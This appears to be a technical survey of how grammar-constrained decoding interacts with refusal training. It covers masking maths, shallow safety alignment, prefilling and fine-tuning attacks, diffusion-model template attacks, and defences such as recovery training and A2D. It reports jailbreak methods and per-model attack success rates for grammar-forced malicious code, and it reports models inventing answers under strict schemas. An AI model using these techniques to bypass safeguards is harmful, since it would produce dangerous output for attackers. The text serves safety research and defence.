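That comparison comes from *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which adapts XGrammar to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling other programs. An agent may have hundreds of tools available, each with its own schema, and the selection can change with every request. When Li and colleagues drew 500 tools at random for each request, no complete grammar recurred, but the software could reuse 95.6% of the component parts. In tests on tool-calling formats, storing these parts and preparing others only when needed helped cut preparation time from over 1,000 milliseconds to about 10.

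XGrammar-2 can also switch a grammar on partway through an answer. The model writes freely until it produces a tag that marks the start of a tool call, such as a request for the weather. The tool's schema then constrains the output until the call is complete, after which the model can write freely again. The model can therefore still ask a question or decline in ordinary prose. If a schema applies from the first token, the model can do this only if one of the schema's fields accepts free text.

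Li and colleagues have built the software into vLLM and SGLang, another widely used program for serving models, and report that response times stayed within 6% of those without constraints. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on such software can therefore constrain its output with little loss of speed.

Guidance gives users of commercial services less choice. The support table in its tutorial lists full constraints for models that run locally, but only JSON generation for OpenAI's models, whether through OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure. Users of those services can still supply a schema that sets which fields an answer has. The providers may offer more than the library supports.

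A tool can mask tokens quickly and still fail on some schemas. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025) reports experiments on 9,558 schemas from real applications, in which some popular implementations achieved only 50% coverage. One reason is that context-free grammars can't, in general, express some JSON Schema requirements, such as the rule that no two items in a list be the same. Other failures came from tokens that cross symbol boundaries and from grammars with an unmanageable number of states. Park and colleagues also found that some existing tools masked valid tokens or never finished preparing a simple grammar.

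*Good-Enough Structured Generation* compares masking with a method that doesn't restrict which tokens the model can choose. The model writes its answer, a checker tests it against the schema, and any errors go back to the model for another attempt. This method achieved 95% coverage and typically added one to three seconds per schema. Models have seen a great deal of JSON in training, so the result may not carry over to less familiar formats. For safety, the added time matters less than the fact that the model can still write a refusal, which the checker will reject as invalid but the application can read.

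Developers can also train a model to work better within a grammar. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a model may put most of its probability on words the grammar forbids. In the paper's example, the model would have written "great" or "huge", but the grammar allows neither. It picks "real", the most probable word left, and ends up with "real disaster" when the right answer was "major success".

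Tuccio and colleagues have the model generate several answers to the same input under the grammar. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each answer on how probable it is given the input and on how well the copy could reconstruct the input from it. Training raises the probability of answers that score better than the rest of their group. The scores are calculated without the mask, because rescaling the probabilities of the allowed tokens can make an unlikely answer look probable.

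The experiments tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translating into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific papers and recognizing names. Training improved results by an average of 9.8 points over always taking the most probable allowed token, although this average combines different scoring scales. Training with only one of the two scores sometimes made a model worse. Both scores reward a plausible answer that preserves the content of the input, and neither measures whether the model should have answered.

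## What a constraint does to the probability of a refusal

Whether a constrained model can refuse depends first on the rule and only then on the model's training. Write L for the set of complete outputs that the rule permits and R for the set of all refusals. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, describe ordinary safety training as an attempt to bring the probability of R close to 1 whenever a request is harmful. A constrained decoder, however, gives every output outside L a probability of exactly zero. If L and R have no member in common, then

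P(refusal | rule) = 0

and this holds whether the unconstrained model would have refused half the time or 999,999 times in a million.

The argument assumes only that the rule excludes every refusal, but some rules that look strict don't. Banning the word "Sorry" leaves many refusals in L. The grammar of a programming language excludes refusals in ordinary prose, but it may accept a program containing only a comment that declines the task.

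### What remains without the refusal

Suppose a developer has trained a sports assistant not to name a favourite team. When a user asks for one, the assistant declines with probability 0.97, answers "A" with probability 0.02 and answers "B" with probability 0.01. A mask then prevents it from declining.

| Reply | No rule | Declining forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0.97 | 0 |
| "A" | 0.02 | 0.667 |
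| "B" | 0.01 | 0.333 |

Rescaling multiplies the two surviving probabilities by 1 / 0.03, or about 33. An answer that appeared once in fifty attempts without the constraint appears two times in three with it.

Stronger training of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose the developer raises the probability of declining to 0.9997, so that "A" falls to 0.0002 and "B" to 0.0001. Users would see a team named a hundred times less often without a mask, but with the mask "A" still gets two thirds of the probability and "B" one third. Masking preserves the ratio between the two answers, so the outcome stays the same as long as training reduces the probabilities of all the permitted answers by the same factor.

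Training on refusals may change the ranking of the other answers as a side effect, but the usual objective doesn't directly target that ranking. Supervised fine-tuning only makes the refusal more likely relative to every other answer, and the usual pair in preference training, as Zhang and colleagues note, compares a refusal with a harmful answer. Such a pair doesn't compare a harmful answer with a harmless one in the same format, so the order of those two may be left over from earlier training.

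The two-thirds probability for "A" does not show that the model secretly prefers that option. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of getting multiple-choice answers from six chat models. The first took the option letter with the highest probability as the opening token, which is the letter greedy decoding would choose under a mask allowing only those letters. The second let the model write freely and used a classifier to identify the option it chose. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two methods disagreed for as many as 66.2% of answers from the smallest Llama 2 chat model and as few as 13.3% from the largest.

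Refusals caused much of the disagreement, even though the first method also counted the option "Refused" wherever a question had one. The prompt's layout also mattered. When it included a sample question with the answer "C", the largest Llama 2 model ranked "C" first about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A ranking that a sample answer can change is weak evidence of what a model would say when writing freely, though these models are old and newer ones may be more consistent.

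### Masking and conditioning

In the team example, each permitted answer is one token long. A longer answer may start with a permitted opening and still turn into a refusal, and a mask that checks only the next token does not account for this.

Suppose the assistant's reply must name a team, and the rule permits two opening words. The model gives "Honestly" (x) a probability of 0.06 and "Definitely" (y) 0.04, and the remaining 0.90 goes to forbidden openings. After x, the model usually continues with something like "I don't take sides", and it names a team only 10% of the time. After y, it names one 90% of the time.

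| Opening | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share under masking | Share under true conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 60% | 14.3% |
| y | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 40% | 85.7% |

True conditioning keeps the model's own distribution over whole replies and discards the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 unconstrained replies, 60 would begin with x and 6 of those would name a team, while 40 would begin with y and 36 of those would name one. That leaves 42 valid replies, of which 6, or about 14%, begin with x. Masking instead picks x 60% of the time, because it compares only the probabilities of the two openings, 0.06 for x and 0.04 for y. The mask blocks the refusal only when the model is about to write "I don't take sides", after x has already been chosen.

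True conditioning multiplies the probability of every valid reply by the same factor, about 24. Masking multiplies the combined probability of valid replies by 100 after x and by only 11 after y. Masking therefore raises the probability most for replies in which the model was most likely to return to a refusal. The same rescaling produced "unches" instead of "inches" in the vowel test.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, express the difference in a formula. To sample exactly from the valid outputs, the software would have to choose each token w with a probability

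Q(w | text so far) ∝ P(w | text so far) × c(text so far, w)

where c is the probability that the model, generating freely from that point, would finish with a valid output. They call c the "expected future grammaticality". Masking replaces c with 1 whenever a valid ending is possible at all, however unlikely. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking and true conditioning agree at a given step only if c is the same for every allowed token. "A" and "B" meet this condition, since either one completes a valid answer, but "Honestly" and "Definitely" don't.

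The gap can be large in practice. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, for a binary string ending in 1. Without a constraint, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000. Only 30% of the constrained strings ended in 1, although the grammar allowed eight strings that did.

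Nie and colleagues measured the gap as a total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With Qwen3-8B, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, and reached 0.996 on a grammar of balanced brackets. The model gave valid bracket strings a total probability of only about one in ten million, so the output distribution depended almost entirely on how the software redistributed that remainder.

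None of these tests involved refusals. For a refusal, the size of the gap depends on how often a model begins to refuse after an opening that the constraint permits. This may be rare if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports from earlier work.

### Correcting the distortion

The simplest exact method, rejection sampling, discards each invalid reply and tries again. In the x and y example, it needs about 24 attempts on average per valid reply. For the sports assistant it needs 33, or 3,333 after the stronger training. The strength of the training therefore still affects how long the user waits, whereas masking removes both the refusal and the wait.

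Computing c directly would avoid the repeated attempts, but it is rarely feasible. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, point out that even a constraint as simple as ending a sentence with "dog" would require adding up the probabilities of all sentences that end that way. Practical methods therefore estimate c or correct for not knowing it.

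Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and learns from its own samples. Suppose that in the example above the model would turn back to a refusal immediately after the opening word. ASAp would then proceed as follows:

1. It assumes that c is 1 for both openings, so x has a 60% chance.
2. If it draws x, it finds that the mask blocks 90% of the probability at the next token, and it lowers its estimate of c for x to 0.1.
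3. On the next draw, x has a weight of 0.006 and y still has 0.04, so the chance of x falls to 13%.
4. Once it has drawn y as well, it lowers the estimate for y to 0.9, and x settles at the correct 14.3%.

The estimates start too high and fall towards the true values without going below them. Park and colleagues prove that they converge as the number of samples grows, but convergence can be slow. They tested Mistral-7B on 36 programming and parsing tasks, with 2,000 samples per task and method. On one task ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and masking only 12. On another ASAp produced 69 and masking 363, because ASAp was still far from its target and masking happened to favour the most likely outcome. Melcer and colleagues explain that ASAp can correct for an invalid output only after encountering it, so it is slower when there are many. Refusals have many wordings, which suggests that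 ASAp would converge slowly when a constraint rules them out.

Locally constrained resampling, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, starts with a complete unconstrained text. It builds a simplified distribution around this text in which each position varies independently, which makes it feasible to condition exactly on the rule. It then draws valid texts from this distribution, weights them to correct for the simplification, and picks one according to the weights. In their illustration, a rule against toxic words changes a sentence that calls a man "full of" something rude into one that calls him full-time employed.

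A faster approach is to learn the correction in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and train a small model to predict, from the parser's current state and the next token, whether the finished output will be valid. During generation, this prediction replaces c. By KL divergence, a standard measure, their best versions were on average four to five times closer to true conditioning than masking was. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. However, the small model needs valid outputs to learn from, and a language model that refuses nearly every request of a certain kind would supply very few.

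Even a perfect correction would not bring the refusal back. Park and colleagues define the target distribution for a complete output w as

Q(w) = P(w) / P(L) if w is in L, and Q(w) = 0 otherwise

where P(L) is the combined probability of all the permitted outputs. The correction changes how the permitted outputs share the probability, but the second half of the definition is the same as under masking. Nor does a more faithful distribution have to be a safer one. In the example, true conditioning raises the share of "Definitely" from 40% to 86%, and that is the opening after which the assistant names a team most readily.

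Uncorrected masking may also make the forced answer worse. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a TypeScript constraint that wrongly rejected some valid programs. When it rejected the continuation the model preferred, the model was pushed into improbable code and sometimes kept generating until it hit a time or length limit. At a low temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. These were ordinary programming tasks that the model had no reason to refuse, but a similar loss is possible when a constraint blocks a refusal, because the refusal is what the model was most likely to write.

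### What the format still allows

A format that excludes refusals may still permit another harmless answer. Suppose the sports assistant declines in 97% of replies, names a favourite in 2.8%, and avoids the question with a fact such as "A play B on Saturday" in 0.2%. The table shows the result of exact conditioning under three rules.

| Permitted replies | Declines | Gives a harmless fact | Names a favourite |
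|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | 97% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| A sentence that begins with a team's name | 0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| "A" or "B" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A schema can come close to the top row if it has a free-text field or a special value for declining. But the model has to give that option enough probability, and training on refusals in prose may not have taught it to. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with a harmless task, showing 13 models a social media post with thousands of likes but no visible replies and asking how people had reacted. The only honest answer was that there was no evidence. The models answered in free text, in a JSON schema that offered "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in a schema that required a concrete value. For six of the models, the table gives the share of answers that invented a reaction.

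| Model | Free text | Schema with a way out | Schema without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. It was almost always honest when the format allowed an honest answer, and never when the format didn't. Gemma 4 e4B invented more with the schema than in prose, even though the schema gave it a way to avoid inventing an answer.

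In these tests the schema was only an instruction in the prompt. Usman also ran five open-weight models with a decoder that enforced it. In about 200 trials where "insufficient evidence" or an empty value was available, the models never used it in the three fields that described the reaction, but they used it 12 times in a fourth field, for how controversial the post was. He concludes that they could produce the value but wouldn't use it in place of an answer. A simpler explanation is that these models rarely abstained even without the schema, since they had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their free-text answers. Usman's posts were also synthetic, and admitting to a lack of evidence isn't the same as refusing a harmful request.

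The middle row describes many programming grammars, which exclude every refusal but still accept many harmless programs. Zhang and colleagues propose training models to write harmless, unrelated code when they can't decline in prose. In the sports example, the equivalent training would swap the two small probabilities, so that without a constraint the assistant gave a harmless fact 2.8% of the time and named a favourite 0.2% of the time. It would still decline 97% of the time, so its score on a test that counted only refusals would not change. If a reply had to begin with a team's name, however, the assistant would name a favourite in 6.7% of replies instead of 93.3%.

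Training can't help when the constraint permits only outputs the developer wanted to prevent, as with a field that accepts only "A" or "B". In a second test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. One field required the customer's mood from a fixed list, and the model invented a mood for all 20 tickets. Another field asked for a quotation but accepted any text, and there the model always wrote that no quote was available.

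Some models avoided inventing an answer by breaking the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% under the strictest schema because it replied in prose to all 40 requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 replied in prose to 39 of 53. On the support tickets, Opus returned JSON with its own fields, including one that gave the status as insufficient data. A decoder that enforced the schema would have blocked all of these replies.

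## Why safety training acts mostly on the first words of an answer

An answer can open with permitted words and still turn into a refusal, as when the sports assistant began with "Honestly" and then declined to take sides. How often a model does this depends on how far into an answer its safety training reaches. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the training mostly changes the first few tokens, a pattern they named "shallow safety alignment".

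### Comparing two models one position at a time

To find where training had changed a model, they compared it with the version that existed before safety training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities p and q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if p and q are identical, and it grows as p puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under q.

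Safety training raised the cookery assistant's probability of opening with "Sorry" from 0.090 to 0.936. The divergence of the trained version from the untrained one was about 2.0, using natural logarithms. If training changed only the probabilities for the first token, then once a reply has begun with "Rain", both versions give the same probabilities for the next word and the divergence is zero.

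Qi and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two open-weight models released both with and without safety training. They collected a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For each position k, they gave both versions of a model the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then compared their predictions for token k. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where they were similar.

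Some of the early peak may have nothing to do with safety, because the trained versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Qi and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues that found a similar fading outside safety contexts. Qi and colleagues' other experiments link the first tokens to harmfulness more directly.

### How much the opening decides

On the same 330 requests, the safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues started the answers of the models without safety training with openings like these and let the models write the rest. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

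| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, untrained Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, untrained Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Across all five openings, the rate of harmful answers fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. These models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on declining. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening phrases more likely.

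Prefilling means fixing the start of an answer and having the model continue from there. When Qi and colleagues fixed the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama model's attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1%. With 40 tokens fixed, it was 57.0%, so the first 5 accounted for most of the increase. Even then, more than 40% of the answers did not get the top score for harmfulness. Safety training may have had some effect at later positions, or the model may have written vague or incompetent answers.

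When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safe Llama model on 100 harmful examples, six weight updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few positions. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, which was strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. The final success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is better evidence than the divergence curves because the researchers intervened on the early tokens and safety changed as a result.

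### Why training neglects the later tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's focus on the first words to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and nobody writes an example answer that gives half of a set of dangerous instructions and then refuses. In preference training with a reward model, the reward model scores answers that the language model generates itself. Once the language model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has little chance to penalise what would have followed.

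Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the cookery assistant is learning to reply "Sorry, I can't write poems", the first word starts with a probability of 0.09 and gets a push of 0.91. After "Sorry, I", the next word might already have a probability of 0.95, which leaves a push of 0.05. The model learns little from the later words because it could already finish the refusal before this training.

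Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. When they measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B without safety training, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening of both refusals and harmful answers, but they describe its typical level as around 0.5. At that probability, the training signal is still half its maximum. The theory therefore explains why the signal is weaker at later positions, but not why it would be absent.

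Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is only part of the problem. They found that a short harmful passage inserted in the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. A model tends to continue the most recent text, wherever it appears. This matters for templates because they can include fixed text between any two gaps, as in the book review where the program supplied 18 of the 31 words.

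### Training on answers that turn back

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of its first token alone. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first token has a probability of zero and the rest, given that token, have a probability of one. The model then never produces the harmful answer in ordinary use, but is certain to complete it once someone supplies the first token.

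Their remedy is to make the rest of a harmful answer unlikely too. Each training example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. For the cookery assistant, an equivalent would be "Rain falls on the sorry, I can't write poems". Ordinary training data doesn't contain such sentences because people don't normally write them.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the trained Llama-2-7B model on 256 harmful requests treated in this way. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To keep the model as helpful as before, they also included harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers. The table shows attack success rates on the same set of 330 requests.

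| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the untrained model also rose at later positions. Helpfulness fell only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the judge preferred the model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

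The recovery-trained model did worst against the optimised text, which still succeeded on nearly one request in five. It also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though in several cases these attacks succeeded less often than on the original model. Llama 2's training process isn't public, so Qi and colleagues could only add recovery examples to a finished model, and they did this for one model. They expected that attackers who knew about the defence might adapt to it.

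Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, judge the method less effective against attacks it wasn't trained on. They build on it by also removing a direction in the model's internal activity that earlier research had found to be strongly associated with refusing. They remove this direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens while training the model to refuse anyway. They report that attack success rates fell by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

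### Suppression deep in the answer

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on safety measures in pretraining, still described deep alignment as an open challenge, based on a range of evidence including Qi and colleagues' results. Kumar, Smith and Yadav reported in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) that the order of the training examples affects how deep the training reaches.

Kumar and colleagues worked with versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the safety training, so any refusals had to come from the new training. Each training example paired a safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same request. To rank the pairs by difficulty, they had each model answer the request and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe one. A pair was easy if the model's answer resembled the safe one.

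Standard preference training presents the pairs in random order and measures progress against one frozen copy of the original model. The new method splits the pairs into three stages, from easy to hard. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds the rest. After each stage, the trained model replaces the frozen copy. Kumar and colleagues trained every model three times with different random seeds.

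To measure depth, they took 200 unsafe answers from their test data and calculated, for each token yₜ,

δ(t) = log P_untrained(yₜ) − log P_trained(yₜ)

with both probabilities conditional on the request and the preceding tokens of the unsafe answer. A positive value means that training made the token less likely. Unlike KL divergence, which compares the predictions for the whole vocabulary, this "per-token suppression" concerns only the token that actually comes next in the unsafe answer.

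Between positions 20 and 100, suppression of unsafe tokens averaged 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method. If these figures are natural logarithms, standard training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and the staged method about 8,100 times less likely. The staged method also produced stronger suppression at nearly all other positions.

| Attack success rate with a harmful opening fixed | No safety training | Standard training | Staged training |
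|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the better resistance to the greater depth. This is plausible, but the staged models were also safer when nobody interfered with the opening. On three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training data, the average share of harmful answers was 23.5% with standard training and 9.9% with staged training. Some of the improvement under prefilling may come from this general gain in safety.

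The suppression figures also need careful interpretation. Even standard training made deep tokens 27 times less likely, yet fixed openings still succeeded on a third to three fifths of requests. Suppressing the tokens of one unsafe answer doesn't stop a model from writing another with the same content. Some suppression at every position is also expected, since this kind of training directly lowers the probability of unsafe answers like those in the test data.

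The method had little effect on general ability, changing scores on two standard tests by about 3 points at most. Versions of the same three models that still had their original safety training had few failures to prevent, and the method left their safety the same or slightly better. Kumar and colleagues didn't try it on models larger than 9 billion parameters.

### Models that fill positions in any order

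The models discussed so far generate the first token of an answer first, but a diffusion language model can generate tokens in any order. It starts from a row of blanks and at each step predicts a token for every blank. The software keeps some of these predictions and leaves the other positions blank for later steps. It can work from left to right, keep the most confident predictions first or choose positions at random, so the last word of an answer may be settled before the first.

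In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) repeated the KL comparison on LLaDA, an open-weight diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, using 150 harmful requests. They compared trained and untrained versions under three filling orders. In all three, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and soon faded. Because this happened even when the order was random, the fading depends on how many tokens are already fixed, not just on their position in the sentence.

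Templates are easy to use with a diffusion model because the fixed text can go anywhere and the model fills in the remaining blanks. One published attack relies on this, and in Jeung and colleagues' tests it succeeded against the existing safety training on more than 80% of requests for each of three models.

The A2D defence trains the model to reject harmful text at any position. During training, random tokens in a harmful answer are blanked out, and the model learns to fill every blank with an end-of-text token. In harmless answers and refusals, it learns to restore the original tokens instead. Because the share of blanks varies from almost none to all, the model is trained to stop both early and late in an answer.

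After this training, the template attack succeeded on 1.3% of requests for LLaDA, 3.5% for its successor LLaDA-1.5 and none for Dream, another diffusion model. Even when a harmful answer lacked only one sentence, the models almost never supplied it. The KL divergence now stayed high throughout generation for every filling order.

The models still answered every question in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On 70 long requests of the same kind from another collection, LLaDA's rate of answering dropped from 55.7% to 47.1% and Dream's from 14.3% to 12.9%, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%.

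In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of when a token is fixed from the effect of its position. Before generation began, they placed a short phrase of refusal or agreement at different points in a 128-token answer. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Phrase and model | No phrase | At the start | Halfway | Three quarters through |
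|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing, LLaDA without safety training | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Refusing, Dream without safety training | 66.5% | 10.9% | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| Agreeing, LLaDA with safety training | 1.3% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Agreeing, Dream with safety training | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

A phrase's influence depends on both when it is fixed and where it stands in the answer. A phrase near the end still influenced LLaDA strongly, because the model could condition on it from the first step. In Dream, phrases in the second half of the answer had only a small effect, so the claim that text fixed early matters regardless of its position holds better for LLaDA than for Dream.

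Wang and colleagues also looked at the predictions that the software didn't keep. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some stage the top candidate for one of the first 16 positions, but the software fixed such a word in place in only 4.1% of these answers, compared with 98% of safe ones. Refusal words stayed prominent for an average of 21 consecutive steps in safe answers and 7 in unsafe ones. A model can thus give considerable probability to refusing and still produce an unsafe answer because the refusal is lost during decoding.

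This suggested a remedy that needs no training. The decoding software fixes a refusal word in place as soon as it has remained a strong candidate for three steps in a row. On one set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream, and scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. On another set, LLaDA's rate rose slightly, from 1.3% to 1.6%. Because the remedy is part of the decoding software, anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

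The two studies differ widely on how vulnerable these models are in the first place. Jeung and colleagues report that a template attack on LLaDA succeeded 82.1% of the time, while Wang and colleagues report 8.6% for the same attack and the same public set of requests. The gap could come from differences in the judge, the answer length or the way they ran the attack.

### Where depth helps and where it can't

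All these methods for deeper training rely on the model being free to stop or turn back. Suppose a user makes the cookery assistant, which should decline poems, begin its answer with "Rain falls on the". Under shallow training, the assistant might finish the poem 98% of the time and decline the rest. After recovery training, it might finish the poem 5% of the time.

| Training | Finishes the poem if any text may follow | Finishes the poem if the rule allows only verse |
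|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 98% | 100% |
| With recovery examples | 5% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, recovery training made no difference because it moved 93 percentage points of probability to an answer that the rule excludes at every position.

Many constraints fall between these extremes. A filter that bans the usual opening words of a refusal works much like a fixed opening, because the model can still decline later in other words. Safety training that extends beyond the first words should therefore help. A schema with one free-text field lets the model refuse only in that field. A grammar that excludes refusals throughout gives it no place to refuse, so Zhang and colleagues treat a safe answer inside the permitted format as something a model has to learn separately.

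Strong suppression of harmful text can still help if the format also allows something harmless. Suppose a rule forbids declining but allows either a harmful poem or a harmless recipe. Before safety training, the model gives the poem a probability of 0.5 and the recipe 0.001. If training makes the poem 27 times less likely and leaves the recipe alone, the recipe gets about 5% of the probability after masking. If training makes the poem 8,100 times less likely, the recipe gets about 94%. Kumar and colleagues didn't test their models under a mask, so nobody knows whether the suppression they measured would favour harmless text or a different harmful wording.

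The end-of-text token in A2D has the same limitation. Jeung and colleagues' tests allowed it in every blank, but a format that required ordinary words there would exclude it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before it decides. The trained and untrained versions of this model diverge throughout the assessment, and most strongly near the decision, so there is no short refusal opening to bypass. However, overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, depending on which decision the experimenters put in.

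## What happened when models could answer only in code, and a training method that helped

A model constrained by a programming grammar cannot refuse in prose, but it can still write a harmless program. Asking it for malicious code therefore tests which programs it prefers to write. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ten models and found that most of the answers were harmful. They then trained three of the models to prefer harmless code, which eliminated about nine in ten of the harmful answers.

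### Ten models and 502 requests

The researchers ran five of the models on their own machines: LLaMA3-8B, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, a version specialised in programming. Commercial providers ran the other five. OpenAI hosted GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Fireworks AI, which runs other developers' models, hosted MiniMax-M2.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-OSS-120B. Both providers let customers supply a grammar.

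Zhang and colleagues took their requests from two public collections, 182 from *RMCBench* and 320 from MalwareBench. For the *RMCBench* requests, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) gathered 392 repositories of malicious code, had a language model summarise what the programs did, and checked and edited the summaries by hand. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced MalwareBench in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*. Specialists on their team wrote its requests, which cover six kinds of malicious purpose. Both collections also include versions with jailbreak prompts added. Zhang and colleagues left these out of the main test so that only the grammar would interfere with refusal.

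Each model answered every request both without a constraint and under a mask built from an ordinary programming language grammar. The request's wording and the model's weights stayed the same. The researchers ran everything three times and averaged the results. They describe a few earlier attacks that also misuse constrained decoding, but those depend on constraints written specifically for a harmful goal.

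Another language model judged the answers. Besides the usual attack success rate, Zhang and colleagues report a stricter measure, the malicious rate, which counts an answer only if its code carries out the request. A program that looks dangerous but leaves out the essential part counts only toward the attack success rate.

### Harmful answers and code that does the job

Adding the grammar raised the average attack success rate from 54.92% to 81.82% on the five local models and from 22.00% to 67.39% on the five hosted models. The stricter measure rose from 36.61% to 54.58% on the local models and from 11.04% to 36.62% on the hosted ones. The table gives each model's average over the two collections.

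| Model | Harmful, no rule | Harmful, grammar | Carries out request, no rule | Carries out request, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.4% | 83.1% | 22.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.0% | 92.2% | 42.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9% | 84.3% | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.9% | 82.8% | 39.7% | 61.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.5% | 66.7% | 35.2% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 32.0% | 52.8% | 15.0% | 31.5% |
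| GPT-5-mini | 25.3% | 52.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.9% | 65.5% | 7.5% | 26.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6% | 82.5% | 8.2% | 45.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 83.4% | 10.1% | 49.6% |

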